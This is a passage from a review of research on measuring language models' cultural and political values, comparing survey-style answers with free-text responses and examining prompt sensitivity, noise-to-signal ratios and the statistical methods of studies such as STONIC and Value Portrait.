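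Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), asking Mistral 7B to reason before answering reduced the number of replies classed as refusals from 116 to 44 out of 3,160. Two studies that give the same model the same survey could therefore exclude different questions if their prompts differ.

### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

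Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind claims that a model is aligned with a culture. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were leading models at the time.

A result is stable if it stays about the same under changes that don't affect the question's meaning. On 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, researchers reversed the scale or asked for the option's text instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same 0-to-1 scale. The researchers' formula weights each format by its share of the answers, so when both formats have the same number of answers, it gives half the difference between their averages, and the real shifts are about twice the reported ones.

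They also had models choose between cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, as did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Ratings on power distance hardly changed. These prompt changes are less trivial than reversing a scale, since a careful reader might well rate a letter differently after giving reasons.

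Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the failure reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than language models. It is still a good reason not to call a model "Swedish" based on a few questions.

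Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a standard country prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Prompts tuned on real human answers cut this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap arises because GlobalOpinionQA contains national totals. National averages sit towards the middle of the scale and close to each other, while a single answer must fall on one option. Tao and colleagues report a more hopeful result, in which country prompting moved GPT-4o close to Jordan on a cultural map. But the map condenses the answers to ten questions into two numbers, so errors in individual answers can cancel out.

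### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how much of a model's position on the cultural map is noise. They repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with twelve models and the map's ten questions, and built the map from 88 countries with complete data. Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, with ten wordings in each of three tones. The standard prompts only described the model as, for instance, an average human being answering a survey. The friendly prompts added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones demanded a direct and decisive answer. In a separate test, each model answered one fixed prompt ten times.

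For each model and question, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers to the fixed prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the model's own answers vary more than the models typically differ from one another.

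Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.40 across repeats and 1.51 across prompts. The models' average answers had a spread of 2.16. The ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35, so this pair of model and question fails.

Three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because a model refused. Of the other 117 ratios, 49 (42 percent) were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The table shows six of the models and their map positions in the standard tone.

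| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

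All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, which again supports the general Western lean, but the exact positions are not reliable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Mistral was the extreme case, and it often failed to give a usable answer about God or abortion, which may have added to the shift. A ratio below 1 shows that a model answers consistently, but doesn't show that its answers measure culture. Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.11 and had the most repeatable answers of all, yet those answers put it off the top of the chart.

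The ratio can overstate the noise because it adds the two standard deviations, which gives the largest possible total. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives Phi-3 Mini 2.06 / 2.16 = 0.95, a pass. Applied to all the models except GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, this rule turns only about 9 of 39 failing pairs into passes. GPT-4o's poor result needs more caution, because the researchers tested its prompts at the default sampling setting. Its σ_prompt therefore already includes some sampling noise, which the formula adds again.

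The denominator is a bigger problem. Despite its name, σ_culture measures the spread between the models the researchers chose, and it includes no data from any country. If Phi-3 Mini's noise stayed at 2.91, a more varied panel with a spread of 3 would give a ratio of 0.97, and a panel of near-identical models with a spread of 0.5 would give 5.8. Testing whether a model can be told apart from Jordan or Finland would require dividing by the spread between countries.

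Nine of the twelve models also have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. These nine failed on 40 of 87 pairs (46 percent), compared with 9 of 30 (30 percent) for the three larger commercial models. Some of the commercial models' figures are too low, because the study recorded no variation between repeats for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall failure rate of 42 percent therefore applies only to these twelve models.

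Noise on one question can also be small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of the 29 alternative prompts, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight wordings produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 percent of WVS questions, but on 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

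### Whether the answers hang together

A model can match a population's average on every question and still combine its answers in ways people don't. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to check whether a model reproduces such correlations.

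He correlated the answers to every pair of questions across human respondents, then did the same across repeated runs of a model, treating each run as one respondent. This gives two tables of correlations. The distance between them is

distance = √( sum over all pairs of (model correlation − human correlation)² )

Suppose there are only two questions, with a correlation of 0.3 in people and 0.9 in a model. The correlation appears twice in each table, so the distance between the tables is √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85, even if the model's average answers match people's exactly. The distance depends on the number of questions, so it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the distances between human populations.

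The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (United States and Iran). The four models Libovický tested had distances of about 1.1 to 2.1 from the human data. Mistral 7B with reasoning and sampling had a distance of 1.62, even though its averages were as close to the American public's as another Western country's are. Its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. Across all the set-ups, those with averages closer to people's tended to match the structure of people's answers less well (r = −0.39).

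The measure detects something that question-by-question scores miss, but the models' rigidity may partly come from the procedure. Each run went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. The measure also requires answers to vary between runs, because a question that a model always answers the same way has no correlation to compare. Treating runs as people is also open to the objection that Sühr and colleagues accept for personality tests.

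### What repairs can fix

Counterbalancing means asking the same question with the options in every order, so that position effects cancel. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put each option in each place once. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses a simpler version and reverses the scale in half of its samples. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, automates such changes.

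Counterbalancing the order of the options removes a model's bias towards a letter, but the averaged answer may still not reflect an opinion. A model that always picks "A" ends up with equal shares for all the options, which gives it a respectable alignment score with any divided population. Reporting the flip rate next to the average would reveal this. Ok and colleagues also tested a method that combines each order with its reverse. It removed about a third of the flips, partly by producing the same wrong answer every time. Researchers couldn't detect this in a value survey, where no answer is marked as wrong.

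Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in a test of stereotypes. Using one fixed order misstated the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet on 7.8 percent of the questions the answer switched between "unknown" and another option when the position changed.

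Averaging over repeated runs divides random noise by the square root of the number of runs. Phi-3 Mini's spread of 1.40 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.44 in an average of 10 runs and 0.14 in an average of 100. Repetition does not reduce a bias that is the same in every run, so reordering is a better use of a small number of runs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on GPT-4 that supports this, though the gain was small.

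Averaging over several wordings keeps one odd phrase from deciding the result. The average still depends on which wordings and tones the researcher picked, so Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, and Nguyen and Ahmad want researchers to report at least one alternative prompt. Rewording can also hide a problem. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, sometimes refused the original question about how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they restored the original, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals came back.

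Refusals should be counted separately, as a share of all attempts. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* reports 8,911 valid answers, 70 malformed ones, 12 technical failures, 5 unanswered questions, 2 invalid values and no refusals among its 9,000 attempts. These counts show how much is missing, but they can't recover the missing answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so it has no position on the map, which requires usable answers to all ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad also left both questions out of the model's noise-to-signal figures, because counting a refusal as zero variation would have made it look perfectly consistent on them.

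## Whether survey answers match what the model writes freely

Researchers can get steadier survey answers from a model by reordering, rewording and repeating the questions, but this doesn't show whether the model takes the same side when a user asks it for a speech or for advice. How well a survey score forecasts behavior outside the survey is called its predictive validity. The most direct way to check it is to give the same model the same question as a survey item and as an open-ended request. Several teams have done this since 2024, and their conclusions conflict.

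### The Political Compass Test

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Respondents react to 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", by choosing one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this test used prompts meant to force a choice.

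The team first showed ten models the propositions and the answer options without telling them to pick one. Neither version of GPT-4 ever picked an option, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 75.8 percent of the propositions. Of 100 sampled replies that picked no option, 95 included a statement that the model could not give an opinion. Even so, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only 6 were refusals. So forcing a choice mostly prevents discussion. Adding pressure to the prompt, such as "or I will lose my job", made GPT-3.5 answer most questions but had little effect on GPT-4.

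This limited the main experiment to two models that complied, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Röttger and colleagues asked them to write about each proposition in ten settings, including a personal blog, an opinion piece and a podcast. The models could write freely, but every prompt asked them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". Its labels matched human labels for 99 of 100 Mistral texts and all 100 GPT-3.5 texts.

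GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions under multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open-ended answers. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

This one-way pattern looks more like a difference in response style than a change of politics. The multiple-choice prompt may make "agree" more likely, or the writing prompt may make "disagree" more likely. In the hand-labelled sample, 79 percent of the written answers disagreed with the proposition. Röttger and colleagues also report that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. But if the reversals all run from agreement to disagreement, their political direction depends on which of the quiz's propositions are worded in a left-wing or authoritarian way. The multiple-choice half also used the "lose my job" prompt and one fixed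 order of options, so the comparison includes the order effects that other researchers have measured separately.

The written answers were also unstable. Switching from one writing task to another reversed GPT-3.5's stance on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10. Under multiple choice, small rewordings had produced contradictory answers on 23 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise making "local rather than global claims", such as reporting how a model writes opinion pieces rather than what its politics are.

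### Four levels of constraint

The Political Compass experiment measured the models' default positions. Two studies from 2025 instead used country prompting to test whether the format changes how closely a model matches a country.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the ten cultural map questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and Hofstede's 24 questions. Each prompt told the model to answer as a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The question then came in one of four formats, shown here for abortion:

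- **Forced choice:** how justifiable is abortion, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? The model may reply only with a number.
- **Reversed:** the same question, but 10 means "never" and 1 means "always".
- **Clear stance:** the model gives its opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable" and must take a side.
- **Free:** the same statement, with an invitation to the model to express itself freely.

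GPT-4o converted the written replies back into numbers on the original scale. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions by hand and found an accuracy of 95.7 percent. For a question with ordered options, the main alignment score is

score = 1 − |model's answer − country's answer| / (number of options − 1)

If a country's answer is 4 on the ten-point scale and the model's is 7, the score is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. The researchers average these scores over the ten WVS questions and express the result as a percentage.

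Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align more strongly with a culture when they can answer freely. The results are more mixed when the English-language scores are averaged over the three countries.

| Model | Forced choice | Reversed | Clear stance | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 67 | 69 | 65 |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61 | 62 | 71 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 53 | 64 | 68 | 62 |
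| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| All five | 67 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

Scores rose by about 3 points overall from forced choice to free answers. The gain came from Llama and Mistral, while GPT-4o's score fell by 8 points. Counting which format scored highest also gives only weak evidence that written formats do better. One of the two written formats scored highest in 10 of the 15 pairs of model and country, but if all four formats were equally likely to score highest, this would happen in 10 or more pairs about 15 percent of the time.

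The paper also reports results in the countries' own languages, but at least part of that table is unreliable. For all five models, the Bengali scores for the last three formats are identical to the English scores for the first three, which looks like a copying error.

The Hofstede results provide even weaker evidence. Kabir and colleagues ranked the six dimensions for each country and correlated the model's ranking with the survey's. All the significant correlations came from the written formats, which fits their conclusion. But only three of the 60 correlations in English were significant, about as many as a 5 percent threshold would produce by chance.

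The written version also changes the content of the questions, not only their format. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is, while the written version asks for a reaction to the most extreme position on the scale. For Hofstede's questions, the subject changes as well. The survey asks how important pleasant colleagues are to the man from Berlin, while the written prompt tests what the model believes about Germans, because it asks for an opinion on the statement that such colleagues are of utmost importance "for the Germans".

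About 5 to 7 percent of the written replies for Germany and the United States fitted none of the survey options, mostly on God and abortion. This never happened for Bangladesh, or for the Philippines, which the researchers added to see whether Bangladesh was a special case. They take the pattern as a sign that the models captured secular, individualist societies, where people treat such matters as private. A simpler possibility is that the model dropped the role and gave its default position, since saying that abortion is for a woman to decide with her doctor is also a typical chatbot answer.

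### GPT-4o in ten scenarios

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Evaluation*, kept each question's wording the same across formats, which makes their comparison cleaner. They used the 72 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that have exactly two options and include answers from the United States, China, Japan and India. They tested only GPT-4o, which answered each question as someone from each country. It gave only an option's number, reasoned before choosing, or replied without options in ten scenarios, such as a phone survey, a radio show and a social media post. They collected 100 replies per question and country in each format, and used GPT-4 to determine the stance of the longer ones.

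The similarity score compares the model's replies with the public's using the Wasserstein distance. When a question has two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the share of the public and the share of replies that choose the same option. If 70 percent of Japanese people answer yes and the model always answers yes, the similarity is 0.70.

| Country | Forced choice | Reasoning first | Free scenarios | Free replies that fitted neither option |
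|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| China | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Bravansky and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions fail to capture the values a model expresses in open-ended answers. Their similarity scores support this only weakly, because open-ended answers scored only about 0.04 higher than multiple-choice ones for every country. In both formats, the United States and Japan were practically tied at the top, followed by China and India.

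The last column is stronger evidence. The main change when the options were removed was that GPT-4o often stopped taking sides. Under forced choice, fewer than 2 percent of replies were unusable, but without options, between 29 and 40 percent took neither side. The researchers excluded these replies before computing the similarity, so the free-scenario scores describe only 60 to 71 percent of what GPT-4o wrote and may overrepresent the questions on which it was most willing to take a side.

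### Evidence that large models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate questions for the United States, China, Germany and Japan on more than 300 topics, including controversial ones such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The set has about 8,000 questions, counting rewordings and translations. They mainly tested GPT-4o and five open chat models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.

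For the multiple-choice format, the team put the options in random order and used the probabilities of the option letters. For the open-ended format, they asked the model to "give me arguments about the following question" in one paragraph. They then used Llama 3 to classify the paragraph as leaning towards supporting or opposing the topic.

They measured consistency with a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The calculation finds the distribution closest to all the answers being compared and averages their distances from it. The result ranges from 0, when a model answers identically in both formats, to about 0.46, when it moves from certain support to certain opposition.

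Moore and colleagues found the large models relatively consistent across formats on this measure. They also compared how well a model's answers to related questions agreed within each format. Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. The gap was largest for Yi and a Japanese model from Stability AI, which were 27 and 57 percent more consistent under multiple choice. Llama 2, however, was 20 percent less consistent under multiple choice.

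The study has advantages over the others. It covers far more topics than the Political Compass, and the larger models showed no order bias. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o agreed substantially with Llama 3's judgements of the paragraphs.

The open-ended task is odd because a request for arguments about euthanasia is likely to produce a balanced paragraph, but the main analysis gave the judge no neutral option. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check on another benchmark in which five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favored neither side. Requiring the judge to label such answers "supports" or "opposes" reintroduces the forced choice at the scoring stage. However, when Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with an option to abstain, consistency hardly changed.

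Their claim that models are at least as consistent as people also needs a narrower reading. It is based on 165 Americans who answered either rewordings of one question or several questions on one topic. None wrote open-ended answers, so there is no human baseline for the comparison between formats. People also answered only yes or no, while the models' answers were probabilities that could shift slightly. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes people look less consistent than they are.

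Base models scored as more consistent than chat models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they favor particular answers. A model that gives each option 50 percent is perfectly consistent on this measure, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models split their answers almost equally whatever the question.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

The largest comparison is *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 35 configurations (models with fixed settings) of open-weight models on 5,144 situations. Of these configurations, 20 were chat models and 15 were base models. The situations come from four existing collections: 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, 1,360 from daily life, 680 short moral ones, and 104 longer social situations. Each collection counts equally in the results.

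Every configuration responded to each situation in three formats. For a rating, the model rated how similar one ready-made response was to its own thoughts, choosing from six phrases that ranged from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For a conflict choice, it chose between two ready-made responses, shown in both orders. For a free answer, it saw only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.

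In one situation, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, the model recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared formats across thousands of situations using a scorer that gives a text a number for each of the ten Schwartz values, positive if the text supports the value and negative if it opposes it. A model's rating profile combines the scores of the ready-made responses, weighted by how highly the model rated each one. Its choice profile subtracts the scores of the response it rejected from those of the response it chose. Its free-answer profile uses the scores of the text it wrote.

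Each profile puts the ten values in order, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With ten values, n = 10. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. The last row of the table uses the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the models also answered.

| Formats compared | Configurations with enough data | Median correlation | Range |
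|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| PVQ and free answer | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

So a typical model's value rankings in its free answers are moderately similar to those in its ratings or choices. The drop from 0.73 to 0.43 probably overstates how much the model's behavior changes, because the rating and choice profiles both depend on how the scorer read the same ready-made responses. Any quirk in that reading affects both profiles alike, whereas the free-answer profile depends on a new text each time.

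Ratings and free answers match less closely when compared one situation at a time. The researchers computed the similarity between a model's rating profile and its free-answer profile for the same situation, then subtracted the similarity for randomly paired situations. The median gain was only 0.07. When they compared ratings with choices, gains ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. A model can therefore rank values in a roughly similar order overall in both formats, while its ratings in a given situation do little to predict which values its free answer will express. The scorer's mistakes also lower the 0.07 figure, so the true link may be stronger.

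Chetvergov and colleagues set conditions in advance for claiming that two formats show the same profile. One was that at least 80 percent of the data had to be usable in each of the four collections. None of the 35 configurations met this condition, mainly because the scorer found no value in 46.9 percent of the free answers, although other scorers found values in nearly all of them. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a shared profile.

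Two of the tests use only ratings and choices, so they need no scorer. In ten configurations, ratings predicted later choices, and this result was consistent across the collections. A typical configuration among these ten chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

In the second test, the model chose between its own earlier free answer and each ready-made response. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answer. The median score was 0.79, where the score is the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose the ready-made response in both orders. This is the strongest sign that the model's choices match what it writes freely. It doesn't show that shared values cause the preference, since a model may also favor its own answer because the wording is familiar or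 the answer is more complete.

### Why the questionnaire correlation is near zero

Didenko and colleagues cite the figure in the bottom row of that table, 0.0367, as showing virtually no alignment between questionnaire answers and free text, and use it to justify a benchmark with a single format. The number is correct and appears in the appendix to *STONIC*, but the conclusion is too strong because both the questions and the format differ in that row.

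The 0.43 figure comes from having the model rate responses to situations and later write about the same situations. The PVQ contains only short descriptions of people, with no situations, which is why Chetvergov and colleagues say they expected a low correlation.

The average rank of each value shows where the formats part ways.

| Value | PVQ | Rating | Choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
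| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Applying Spearman's formula to these average ranks gives 0.15 for the PVQ and free answers, and 0.10 for the PVQ and the ratings. The second correlation is just as low even though the ratings use the same kind of "like me" scale as the PVQ and involve no writing. The comparison is rough because the averages cover slightly different sets of models, but it suggests that most of the gap between the PVQ and free answers comes from replacing abstract portraits with concrete situations, and from the accompanying change in scoring.

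Universalism, which covers equality, tolerance and care for nature, shows how this happens. The models endorse it when asked about it directly in the questionnaire. In the free answers, the scorer detected it only 4.5 percent of the time, but where it did, the text almost always supported it. A value's free-answer score is roughly how often it comes up multiplied by how positive the text is about it, so universalism gets 0.045 × 0.96 = 0.04. Achievement comes up in 21 percent of answers, with less consistent support, and gets 0.21 × 0.66 = 0.14. Universalism ranks ninth because the situations seldom raise it or the scorer seldom detects it, not because the models reject it.

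The choice of situations matters in the same way, because a different mix would change the ranking of values and therefore the correlation. Security ranked first in the free answers to the AI dilemmas, conformity ranked first in daily life, and benevolence ranked first in the longer social situations.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, because correlations between two unrelated rankings of ten values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.33. The 14 results range from −0.18 to 0.46, and all but the highest could easily come from models whose two rankings are unrelated. However, a modest real link would also be hard to detect.

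### How far the verdicts really conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as consistent. Röttger and colleagues, whose study is the most pessimistic, count reversals and report that GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 of 62 propositions. Moore and colleagues average distances, with a complete reversal worth 0.46. If GPT-3.5's reversals were complete and its other answers didn't change, its average distance would be 19/62 × 0.46, or about 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.17 for Mistral 7B. Moore and colleagues call Llama 3 relatively consistent within topics with an average distance of 0.19, so by their standard GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B would be relatively consistent too.

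Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different purposes. An average may be enough for a rough picture of a model's politics. Someone who wants to know what the model will write about a particular law needs the count of reversals, and a method that is wrong in nearly a third of cases is unreliable for that purpose.

Alignment scores measure how similar a model's answers are to a public's, so they can stay the same even when the model changes its answers. Suppose 60 percent of a public says yes to each of two questions. A model answers "yes" and "no" under forced choice, then "no" and "yes" when writing freely. It has reversed both answers, yet its average similarity to the public is 0.5 both times. The small differences that Bravansky and colleagues found between formats therefore can't show that GPT-4o took the same positions, and a large difference wouldn't show which positions it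 had changed.

Differences in topic explain some of the remaining conflict. Nearly every proposition on the Political Compass is contentious, while Moore and colleagues included subjects such as national parks. In their data, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. Its inconsistency also varied among controversial topics, from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. But they report this breakdown for rewordings and related questions, not for differences between the two formats, so we can't tell how much of the conflict topic explains.

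The size and age of the models probably matter too. The two models behind the 2024 reversals were small or old even then, and Moore and colleagues left out most models below 34 billion parameters. But these differences can't explain all of the disagreement, because three of the teams tested GPT-4o and still reached different results. Bravansky and colleagues found that it matched countries slightly better in free answers, Kabir and colleagues' scores show a worse match in free answers, and Moore and colleagues judged the model fairly consistent.

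The 2026 results suggest that progress has been uneven. Qwen3.6 27B, one of the newest models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested, chose the response it had rated higher 86 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the much older Mistral 7B. The link between its ratings and its free answers to the same situations was also stronger but still weak, at 0.11 compared with 0.04 for Mistral 7B. None of these studies includes a leading commercial model from 2026.

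## Why survey answers and free text come apart

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the gap between survey answers and free text. Survey items make it clear what they are testing, free text lets a model stay neutral, real situations bring values into conflict, and what a model writes about itself may have little to do with the rest of its output. All four can be true, but they lead to different predictions about whether better questions would close the gap.

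### Survey items reveal what they test

One PVQ item describes someone who thinks it very important to help the people around them. Readers can easily tell what this item measures and which answer sounds better. People often adjust their answers to such questions to look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding, and training on human approval could teach a model to do the same. A user who asks what to do about loneliness gives no hint of what is being measured or which answer sounds better.

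Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this explanation on eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They gave each model the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to realistic replies to users.

The replies came from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built by the same research group. It contains 104 real questions, 26 from each of four sources: two archives of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and the Dear Abby advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, 520 in all. Then 681 people filled in the 21-item PVQ and rated how similar some of the replies were to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who rated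 it closer to their own thoughts also tended to score higher on that value, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

Han and colleagues recruited participants worldwide through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and balanced them by age and gender. But the survey was in English and the group had limited ethnic diversity, so the links between replies and values may differ in other populations.

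Some of the links between raters' values and the replies they liked are surprising. Raters who liked a reply advising a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues tended to value achievement more (a correlation of 0.49) and benevolence less (−0.34). Some links are probably noise. Song and colleagues used 286 of the 5,200 correlations between ten values and 520 replies. With 46 raters per reply, about 110 of the 5,200 would reach 0.3 by chance even if no reply had anything to do with values.

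They scored each value by how probable the model found the replies linked to it:

score(value) = average over questions of (average log-probability of the replies linked to that value)

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so longer replies tend to have lower log-probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the average per token. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a sum of −4.6 and an average of −1.54. Adding a fourth with probability 0.5 lowers the sum to −5.3 but raises the average to −1.32.

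Each method ranks the ten values for each model. The table shows the average rank correlation over the eight models.

| Rankings compared | Sum over tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PVQ-40 and reply probabilities | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| PVQ-21 and reply probabilities | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Some of the 0.74 agreement between the questionnaires is expected, because the shorter one is a cut-down version of the longer one. Still, they agree with each other far better than with the reply probabilities. The weak agreement with the reply probabilities, about 0.3, also depends on how the replies are scored, and it varied between models, from −0.08 for Qwen3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B.

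A low correlation would mean little if the PVQ did not predict people's reactions to these replies. Song and colleagues checked this with data from 559 of the human participants. They used four fifths of these people to work out which replies went with which values, then tested the result on the remaining fifth. Those people gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles (p = 0.001), so questionnaires do predict which replies people choose as their own.

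The link in humans is weak, however. The partial correlation was 0.06, which explains less than half a percent of the remaining variation in ratings. Most participants rated replies to only eight questions, too few to compute a separate profile for each person. The check shows that the replies can be used to detect values, but not how closely a person's two profiles would agree, which could be at 0.3 or at 0.9. Without that number, we can't conclude from the models' 0.3 that they are less consistent than people.

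### Hiding the purpose of a question

Song and colleagues then showed each model an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. The average F1 was 0.69 for the 40-item PVQ and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies. The noisy links between replies and values may explain part of this difference, since a reader would be unlikely to guess that advice to call an old friend goes with achievement.

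Models also gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same value. The value an item measured explained 53 percent of the variation in a model's PVQ-40 scores, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. It explained about 4 percent of the variation in reply probabilities, no more than expected by chance. Consistent questionnaire answers could come from models recognizing which items belong together, though researchers have often read them as a sign of stable values.

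To separate these possibilities, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. The security item, which had described a person who wants secure surroundings, now describes one who checks the locks twice before bed and prefers streets where little happens. The share of variation explained by the value fell from 53 to 43 percent, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Rewriting a personality questionnaire in the same way cut the figure from 49 to 24 percent, with a drop in every model. Agreement between the PVQ and the reply probabilities rose from 0.31 to 0.42.

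The experiment supports the explanation more clearly for personality than for values. It was a weak test for values because models still recognized most of the rewritten value items, with F1 falling only from 0.70 to 0.63. The rewriting also replaced abstract statements with concrete habits, and that change alone might have brought the answers closer to the reply probabilities.

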